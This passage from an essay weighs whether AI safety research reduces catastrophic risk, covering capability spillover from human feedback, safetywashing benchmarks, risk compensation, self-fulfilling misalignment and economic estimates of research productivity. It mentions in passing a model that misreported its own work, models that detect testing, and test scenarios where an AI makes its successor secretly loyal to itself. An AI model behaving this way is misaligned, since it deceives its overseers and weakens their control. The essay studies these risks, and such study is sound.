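| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling untrusted systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva's main purpose is to criticise the field for ignoring racism, and none of the safety papers names Black communities in its abstract. The figures also suggest that even catastrophic risk receives little direct attention at these conferences.

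A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts alone. A second model agreed with it 85% of the time on whether safety was a central concern of a paper, but chance could account for much of that agreement. The count also leaves out system cards, company reports and papers that appeared only online, where much of the work on scheming and dangerous capabilities is published. So people do measure how deployed systems behave, but mostly inside the companies that sell them. Academic researchers contribute findings and methods, and largely leave developers to test whether they work in practice.

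### What would have happened anyway

Showing that a method spread and worked does not prove that it had counterfactual impact. Companies need systems that do what customers ask, and would have looked for ways to build them even if nobody had worried about the far future. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* advertises Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", which suggests that alignment has commercial value.

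Whether a method would have been developed anyway matters most for learning from human feedback. A language model that ignores instructions is a poor product, so someone would probably have found a similar method before long. The same is true of training agents to resist manipulation by hostile web pages or to avoid deleting a customer's files. The researchers who did this work first may have brought it forward by only a year or two.

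Other work has a much weaker market. Few customers will pay more for a model because researchers have checked it for goals that it would reveal only after gaining power. A fault that doesn't show up in ordinary use won't hurt a company until it causes a disaster, and much of the harm would then fall on other people. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says that safe AI may be somewhat profitable if customers demand it or companies fear costly regulation, but that competition may distort the calculation. Audits for hidden objectives, safety cases and methods for supervising systems smarter than people therefore seem less likely to appear on time without researchers who care about them for reasons other than profit.

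The same feature makes it harder to get developers to adopt such work. In a hypothetical example, a new method comes too late if it arrives after a critical moment, and that moment is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years. A finding made now matters only if developers use it and the critical moment arrives before someone else would have made the same finding.

| | Method with commercial value | Method without it |
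|---|---|---|
| Delay before someone else finds it | 6 months | 4 years |
| Chance that the critical moment falls within the delay | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that developers adopt it | 95% | 30% |
| Chance that the finding makes a difference | 4.75% | 12% |

With these figures, the method without commercial value is about two and a half times as likely to matter. If its chance of adoption fell from 30% to 10%, its chance of mattering would be 4%, slightly below that of the commercial method. An altruistic researcher should therefore look for problems that the market neglects but whose solutions a developer could use at little cost or under pressure from regulators.

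Many projects have both commercial and safety value. GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of misreporting its own work would have annoyed customers, and it would also be dangerous in a system that does alignment research. Commercial pressure favours fixing the lies that customers notice, but gives much less reason to fix those that nobody catches. Training against only the visible lies could leave a model that lies more carefully.

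A researcher's counterfactual impact also depends on where they work. Someone inside a leading company can see its unreleased models and change how it trains them, so a good method can be put to use quickly. But the company would usually have hired someone else for the job. If the person it hires achieves ten units of work and the runner-up would have achieved eight, the hire adds two units at the company, plus whatever the runner-up then achieves elsewhere. Someone who starts a line of research that no company is funding may not be taking anyone else's place.

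Outside researchers can also check the companies' claims, as the AI Security Institute did with Astra, but they usually lack access. Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which one team could only talk to the model, shows how much access can matter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme meant to provide it. Since November 2026, four organisations that study or test AI models (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) have been taking part in the programme to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI has set rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results. The programme's value will depend on whether the assessors can publish findings that OpenAI would rather keep private.

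A method that one company finds also has to reach its rivals. Publication spreads general techniques, but companies may keep back details that would help competitors. Felstead suggests that they could exchange alignment methods, report incidents to one another and test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. He adds that they may hesitate because competitors who agree to share sensitive information, or to pause development together, risk an investigation under American antitrust law, even if the agreement would make everyone safer. Clearer legal guidance could therefore raise the value of existing alignment research.

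## How safety research can add to the danger

A safety finding that developers adopt can do harm as well as good, because it may make AI more capable or encourage companies to take bigger risks. If developers ignore the finding, it usually does no harm. Concern about safety has side effects too, since models learn from what people write about dangerous AI, and people who worried about AI founded several of the companies that build it. Δ*p* is the benefit minus all these harms, so it can be negative.

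### Did human feedback speed up AI?

Capability spillover occurs when research meant to make AI safe also makes it more capable. People argue about it mostly in connection with learning from human feedback, which was used to train ChatGPT.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought deeper alignment problems were hard to study until someone had put the basic solution into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also rely on the same techniques. He did not think RLHF had mattered much commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had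 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

When Christiano wrote this, ChatGPT was two months old and, by one bank's estimate, had 100 million monthly users. One critic replied that human feedback was the main difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. The critic compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He argued that people would have noticed soon anyway.

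Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates are for the whole product, and human feedback was responsible for only part of the effect.

A partial test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and the critic took its behaviour as evidence that a chatbot needs training with human feedback to be a viable product. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

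If someone else would have developed the method anyway, as Christiano claims, he deserves less blame for any harm it caused and equally less credit for its benefits. If he brought it forward by a year, useful chatbots and research on the method's weaknesses could both have started a year earlier. His defence therefore depends on whether safety researchers gained more from the extra year than developers did. He also argued that holding back useful methods could backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more abrupt once they caught up.

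### Judging research by the balance

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire. They propose judging research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. In a hypothetical example, ordinary progress adds two points of safety for every ten points of capability. A project that adds the same amounts leaves the balance unchanged, even though its researchers can truthfully report a safer model. The balance would improve if the project added the two points of safety without adding any capability.

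This standard is useful for choosing between projects, but it can rule out too much. A method that makes models more useful may still be worth having if later safety work depends on it. Christiano believes this is true of human feedback, and he compared avoiding such work to lobbying against a better tax code so that people keep resenting taxes.

### Safety scores that measure capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika later helped test how often safety research measures something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each language model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of test results that captures the most variation between models. It captured about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models in the study.

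They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that they are reversed, with the most capable model the least safe. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
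|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
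| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined largely tracked how capable the models were. A company could raise its scores on those tests just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

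The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the truth, shows how this can happen. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09. Lower is better, so the more capable model appears to judge its own reliability better. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% in the table for a measure of calibration error alone.

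Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should avoid problems that bigger models will solve anyway, and that "alignment theory" is a counterproductive guide to research. The first conclusion follows fairly well from the data. The second is too strong, because MT-Bench measures whether people like a model's answers, not whether the model pursues its developers' goals when nobody checks. A high correlation between MT-Bench scores and general capabilities is a good reason to distrust the test, but it is weak evidence about the value of research on hidden goals.

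The correlations also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Companies that spend the most on computing power may also work hardest on training their models to behave safely, and then size and safety would rise together even if size alone did nothing for safety. The study covers models of its time, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, so newer tests need their own correlations. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test report its correlation.

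### Safer technology, bolder developers

Safety research can add to the danger even if it contributes nothing to AI capabilities. Economists use the term risk compensation for people's tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

*Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to a single AI developer with no competitors. Let *S* be the amount of safety work available and *C* the level of capability the developer chooses. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup>. If the developer avoids it, the outcome is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value the developer places on a world that survives without AI. The developer chooses *C* to maximise

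*e*<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup> × (*C* + *k*).

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. The table uses an invented value of 10 for *k*. The last two columns limit capability to 30, because developers can't build whatever they like.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability with a limit of 30 | Chance with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
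| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 30 | 47% |
| 80 | 70 | 42% | 30 | 69% |
| 300 | 290 | 38% | 30 | 90% |

At first, safety work makes catastrophe more likely, because it leads a developer who would otherwise have built nothing to build something risky. Aircraft had a similar history. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying about as much as they wanted to, further safety work prevented many deaths. The limit in the last two columns has the same effect as this limit on how much people want to fly.

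Competition can make the problem worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the results of a model, built by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, in which companies trade safety against performance. In the model, a safety breakthrough makes a system with any given performance less risky, but it also lets each company push performance further to beat its rivals, which can wipe out the whole safety gain. Safety work reliably helps when companies are so close to the limit of what they can build that more performance would be prohibitively expensive.

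Total risk rises in this model only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and the companies' chances of winning depend on performance in one particular mathematical way. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, so competition usually erodes the benefit instead.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a reversal more easily in a race between two states. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. If it waits, it may master the technology and can then use it safely. In one example, the rivals are only moderately hostile, one starts ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster.

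If the most powerful version carries a 22% risk of disaster, then in the safest equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither state gains by abandoning), both states wait while one is ahead and deploy only the weaker version if the other catches up. The race then ends in disaster about 4% of the time. If research cuts the 22% to 15%, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the chance of disaster rises to about 16%. Even cutting the risk to 5% would leave the chance of disaster at about 5%, slightly higher than before the research.

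Safety research is more likely to help when the rivals are more hostile, because they would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. Both models have the odd implication that better safety methods do the most good when the developers who care least about safety use them.

Other models give more mixed results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low and cannot keep racing if it is high. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that making computing power cheaper for developers can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear some of the cost when it goes wrong, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition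 among those businesses generally leads the model's developer to invest more in safety, but this incentive covers only harm that the businesses have to pay for.

These results are all theoretical, and the size of the effects depends on how developers decide what to release. If a company releases a system as soon as it is 99% reliable, research that gets it to 99% sooner brings the release forward without making the released system safer. If the company weighs reliability against speed and price, some of the improvement in reliability will reach the public.

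When discussing the single-developer model, its author accepted that safety concerns were hardly holding companies back at the time, which would make risk compensation weak. He expected this to change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the change has begun. A company that shelves a model because of a safety fault may well release a similar one once researchers fix the fault. Safety research is meant to fix such faults, but a fix can therefore put a more capable model into use.

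### Stories that models learn from

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that deceive their developers. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on many descriptions of badly behaved AI comes to behave that way. If they are right, alignment researchers add to this risk by publishing papers that describe such behavior.

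In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four fairly small language models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

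The researchers then put the models in 4,174 imagined situations and had them choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had written artificial documents about situations like those in the first column of results below, but none about situations like those in the second.

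| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to lead these models to make more misaligned choices, but the evidence that stories of misaligned AI are the cause is fairly weak. Adding more of these stories raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points, and had no effect in situations the stories did not cover. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model with extra stories made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. They also report that other ways of adding such stories did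 cause lasting harm.

The good examples had a much stronger effect, which persisted after the later training. When the researchers also instructed the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. Adding the examples only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit. Average scores across seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

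Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and a much larger model might respond differently. The filter also removed about 9% of the training documents, including fiction and news as well as safety research, so we can't tell from the experiment how much harm the research papers did. Even if the papers do some harm, researchers have little reason to stop publishing, because developers can leave the papers out of the training text or, as this experiment suggests, add better examples.

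### Companies founded out of concern

People who feared advanced AI helped to found several of the companies now racing to build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. Early in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, he suggested to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They launched OpenAI in December. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to influence its approach to safety. In 2021, Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of research on AI risk, led its first investment round.

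Altman has also said that Eliezer Yudkowsky got many people interested in building advanced AI, helped DeepMind raise money, and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

Concern about safety therefore contributed to the founding of these companies, but whether this made the world more dangerous is conjecture. More companies may mean a faster race, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. In the discussion of his 2023 essay, Christiano said that the strongest argument against people like him was that they had helped to train language models at all, and that human feedback was a minor issue by comparison.

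On the other hand, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had the money and chips to develop it even if nobody had founded a rival out of fear of Google. The newer companies also produced many of the safety methods the industry now uses. Anthropic says it had a version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. But it released Claude in March 2023, once others had narrowed the gap, and its models are now among the most capable in the world. Nobody can observe how Google would have behaved without these competitors.

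These effects are better evidence about the history of the movement than about the next research project. Another interpretability paper is very unlikely to inspire a new AI company. A researcher's choice of employer matters more, because a talented person who joins a leading developer to work on safety may also help it stay ahead.

### Which research is most exposed

Safety research makes models more capable mainly when it develops training methods that make them do what users ask. Research on supervising systems smarter than people also does this when it measures success by how many difficult questions the system gets right. Work on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge is less likely to have this effect, since the *Safetywashing* results suggest that greater capability alone makes both problems worse.

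Risk compensation affects anything that lets a developer release a system it would otherwise have held back, which can include research with almost no spillover into capabilities. Defences against jailbreaks barely make a model more capable, but a company that trusts them may release a model with much more knowledge of biological weapons. The discussion of *Notes on risk compensation* points out that evaluations are less exposed to this problem, because they can show a developer that its system is more dangerous than it thought. A falsely reassuring evaluation has the opposite effect, which is one more reason to worry about models that can detect when they are being tested.

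Self-fulfilling misalignment is a concern mainly for people who publish detailed accounts of how an AI system might deceive its developers, including the scenarios they use to test for deception. The incentive to build larger models is strongest in research that needs the largest ones. Theoretical work and experiments on small open models don't create this incentive.

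## Estimates of how much risk research removes

The leverage formula requires a number for how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and no such number exists. The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened already.

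Developers can measure how often their models misbehave, but the drop in misbehavior that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mean that the risk of catastrophe dropped as much. Catastrophe might depend mainly on faults that tests miss, and a more capable model can do more damage with each fault. An irreversible loss of control could also happen only once, so nobody will be able to compare its frequency before and after a discovery.

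Without a measurement of how productive alignment research is, economists can still calculate how much spending a given level of productivity would justify and how productive the research would have to be to meet a given safety target.

### What reducing the risk would be worth

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much people would spend on reducing AI risk if they cared only about their own lives. In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and lowering a one-time risk of extinction that arrives in about ten years. They should keep spending until another dollar would cost more in lost consumption than it buys in protection. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, then at that point

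*s* / (1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life.

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more on reducing it. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, and average consumption in 2023 was about $56,000, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes the risk to be 1% and thinks the elasticity is plausibly at least 0.01. The right-hand side is then

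0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

which suggests spending at least 1.8% of GDP. The value of life comes from established policy, and surveys of AI researchers give risks above 1%. The elasticity is a guess.

In the full model, Jones replaces this guess with a curve. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

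He also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them and almost always zero in the rest. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. With the other inputs at their baseline values, this happens if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

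The random draws assume that spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, with every level equally likely. This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it isn't evidence that spending works. Someone who thinks nobody can align a superintelligence would put the figure for alignment research close to zero.

Jones gives future generations no weight in these results, so people who reject longtermism can use his argument unchanged, provided they accept his assumptions about effectiveness. If he adds one future generation as large as the present population, the baseline optimum rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

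His "mitigation" also covers much more than alignment research. The risk includes people using AI to design a deadly virus, so spending on vaccines might count. He compares mitigation with the response to Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity. A government that accepted his figures would still have to decide how much of the money to spend on alignment.

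The optimal spending levels in this draft, from March 2025, also look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption, after discounting and allowing for the ten years that pass first, so removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth about 0.4 years of consumption, a quarter of the cost. The likely reason is that the model measures the value of life against one year's consumption but measures spending against a decade's income.

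If both use the decade, the optimum in the baseline is to spend nothing, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median in some surveys of AI researchers, the optimum would be about 8% of GDP. The general argument still holds for people who think the danger is that large, but the published percentages are a poor guide for setting a budget.

### A billion dollars of AI safety

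Greaves and MacAskill needed a figure for AI to compare with their figures for asteroids and pandemics. They acknowledged that there was no hard quantitative evidence, so they relied on judgement. They assumed that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of at least 0.001 percentage points.

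On this figure, each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives if 10<sup>24</sup> people are still to come, a million lives if 10<sup>18</sup> are, and 100 lives if 10<sup>14</sup> are. $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. Even on the smallest estimate of the future population, the spending would still match bednets if it achieved 4,000 times less than Greaves and MacAskill assume.

If only the eight billion people alive today count, the $1 billion would save 80,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $12,500. That is very cheap by the standards of American safety rules, but about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets.

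These assumptions are far more optimistic than those in Jones's model. In his baseline, removing the first 1% of the risk costs about 3% of a year's GDP, or more than $800 billion for the United States. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion is enough. Jones's figure is several hundred times larger, and there are no measurements to show which is more accurate.

### How productive research would need to be

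Gan models an AI company during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms the top human experts at almost every mental task. The company divides a growing amount of computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Some of the risk comes from running the current model and builds up month by month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model, however quickly the company takes it.

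Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *K*, which reduces both kinds of hazard:

hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>.

Adding about 0.69 to *K* halves the hazard. In the basic version of the model, knowledge never goes out of date, so a method that researchers find early protects every later AI model. If the hazards over the whole period add up to *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>.

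Suppose a regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 4.9% a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. In Gan's scenario, if researchers had learned nothing about safety, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit, so they need to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for the delay the regulator allows.

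If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would be too short, and no set of rules could satisfy both promises. Anyone who makes both promises therefore has to believe that research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Calculating this threshold doesn't require knowing the true productivity.

The real requirement is higher, because a company that gave all its computing power to safety would never develop the next model. Gan describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The company does only safety research for a year, then develops its models at the original pace. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can repeat the original development with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the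 original full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

### Where the assumed productivity comes from

Gan took the main inputs from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). In the example, takeoff at full speed lasts a year and a half and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors held each company to a limit on risk, the chance would fall to around 40%. The AI Futures Project says it is "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and it offers the numbers "for the sake of example".

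To estimate the productivity of safety research from these numbers, Gan treats the limit on risk as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues with its usual 5% of computing power. For the chance of catastrophe to fall from 75% to 40%, each month of this research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

That figure probably overstates how much research reduces risk. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, companies would also have reasons to choose safer designs, monitor their systems more closely and withdraw models they caught misbehaving. These measures would account for some of the improvement, but Gan attributes all of it to what researchers learn during the pause. Gan calls this attribution a modelling assumption and the results a scenario, not an estimate.

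The scenario starts from a judgement that safety research works, so it isn't evidence for that judgement. It is more useful for working out what follows from the judgement and which conclusions change if the judgement changes.

### Moving computing power to safety

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks what a company could achieve by moving computing power from its customers to safety research. Capabilities research keeps its usual half of the computing power, so development isn't delayed. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months of average service.

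If the company raises safety's share of computing power from 5% to 14.8% and keeps it there, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Giving safety a larger share at the start and a smaller one later reduces the chance further, for the same total loss to customers. In the best such plan Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5% halfway through the growth in capability, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%. Early research helps more because it protects every later model, and customers lose less because the early models are weaker and the company has less computing power.

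When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%, a fall of 11 percentage points instead of 24. But total hazard falls by about 49% in both cases, because Gan assumes that research removes the same proportion of it. Anyone who thinks the initial risk is small should expect research to remove fewer percentage points, even if they agree with Gan about its productivity.

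The basic scenario also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, perhaps because highly capable AI that is still under control helps align its successors. This assumption can matter as much as productivity. In a variant where the final model stays as dangerous as before until further research makes it safer, a plan that would otherwise reduce the risk to 58% leaves it above 99%.

Not knowing how productive safety research is causes less of a problem when dividing up a fixed budget. Gan compared ten versions of safety research, with different productivities and different assumptions about how well knowledge carries over to stronger models. Safety work did not speed up capabilities in any of them. A plan chosen in advance, without knowing which version was true, came within 0.28 percentage points of the best similar plan chosen with that knowledge.

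Knowing whether safety work speeds up capabilities was worth more, up to 5.9 percentage points in the main case. If it does, customers get better models sooner, so the company can do more safety work for the same loss of service. It is unusual for capability spillover to make more safety research possible.

### A larger field and diminishing returns

The value of more research also depends on how much people already do. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical AI safety work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

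The estimate of 600 technical researchers may be too low. Silva's count of 2025 conference papers on safety is more than twice that number, and most papers have several authors. Many of those authors may study safety only part of the time, so the size of the field depends on whether they are included.

Funding has grown faster than the number of researchers. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote their paper, they knew of only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which spent under $30 million a year on it. Open Philanthropy's successor gave about $400 million in 2025.

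AI companies themselves may now spend more than that on safety. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated about 6% of its research computing power went to safety during one week of 2026. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of that year. If half of this was for research and that week was typical, Anthropic would have spent about $170 million on computing power for safety in three months. At that rate, it would spend more on this in a year than Open Philanthropy's successor gave in total in 2025.

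*Safety Research & Resources* puts the ratio of safety to capabilities spending at 1 to 10,000 or worse. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure, which implies a ratio of about 1 to 16 within the company's research. The first estimate may leave out most of the safety work that AI companies do themselves. Anthropic chose what to label as safety, and some of that work also improves its products.

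As the field grows, each additional researcher probably achieves less. If progress rises with the logarithm of total work, as in the model that MacAskill and colleagues used for neglectedness, the doubling of the technical field between 2022 and 2025 halved what one more researcher adds. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we should expect diminishing returns because sensible funders choose the most promising projects first, leaving weaker ones for later.

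Gan assumes a different form of diminishing returns. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a company learns from the models it already has in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share that goes to safety. If *f* is the share as a multiple of the usual 5%, then

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √*f*.

Doubling the share a company gives to safety from the usual 5% to 10% makes learning about 21% faster. Going from 10% to 15% adds another 16% of the original speed, and going from 50% to 55% adds only 8%. A company that gave everything to safety would learn 2.74 times as fast as one giving the usual share. It would halve the hazard in about 2.9 months, compared with about eight months at the usual share.

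Even if every halving of the risk took the same effort, each one would remove half as much risk as the one before. Going from 4% to 2% removes two percentage points, and going from 2% to 1% removes one.

Some changes could instead raise the returns to research. Amodei argues that researchers can learn much more from current models than from earlier ones, and AI systems that do reliable research would make each human researcher more productive. Returns also differ between topics. Few of the papers in Silva's count are mainly about catastrophic dangers such as scheming, so a researcher who works on those dangers may face much less competition than the size of the whole field suggests.

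### The cost of one percentage point

In one plan from Gan's second paper, the company raises the share of computing power for safety from 5% to 14.5% throughout takeoff, and customers lose the equivalent of about 61 days of average service. That loss is the same however much the researchers learn, so the number of days lost per percentage point of risk removed depends on how productive the research is.

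The first three rows of the table use Gan's results for 0.25, 1 and 1.5 times the assumed productivity. The last three divide every hazard by about five, so that the risk at full speed is 25% at the assumed productivity. The risk at full speed changes with productivity because the company does some safety research even at full speed.

| Hazard | Productivity | Risk at full speed | Risk with the plan | Points removed | Days of service per point |
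|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Gan's scenario | 0.25 | 97.9% | 96.8% | 1.2 | 52 |
| As in Gan's scenario | 1 | 75.0% | 58.1% | 17.0 | 3.6 |
| As in Gan's scenario | 1.5 | 51.1% | 30.7% | 20.4 | 3.0 |
| About a fifth as large | 0.25 | 55.2% | 50.9% | 4.3 | 14 |
| About a fifth as large | 1 | 25.0% | 16.5% | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| About a fifth as large | 1.5 | 13.8% | 7.3% | 6.5 | 9.5 |

With the original hazards, a sixfold difference in productivity changes the price about seventeenfold. When research is weak, the total hazard is so high that catastrophe is almost certain even after the plan removes 12% of the hazard.

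With lower hazards, the highest price is only twice the lowest, and the plan removes the most risk when research is moderately productive. If research is very productive, the usual 5% already prevents most of the danger. The same pattern appeared in the comparison of easy, open and hopeless cases.

Giving up even 52 days of service for each percentage point of risk removed could be worthwhile. By Jones's reasoning, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, and two months of one company's AI services are unlikely to be worth that much to most people. On these assumptions, the plan is worthwhile unless safety research achieves almost nothing or does harm.

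Choosing between research and an alternative is much harder. Suppose that stricter outside audits would reliably lower the risk by one point for every ten days of service given up. Whichever set of hazards is right, safety research is a better choice than the audits if it is as productive as Gan assumes, but not if it is a quarter as productive. Nobody can currently distinguish between these two levels of productivity.

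## Whether work now counts for more than work later

The impact of safety research also depends on its timing. Work done decades before advanced AI arrives may address the wrong problem, and work done just before it arrives may come too late for anyone to use.

### Poor sight and early steering

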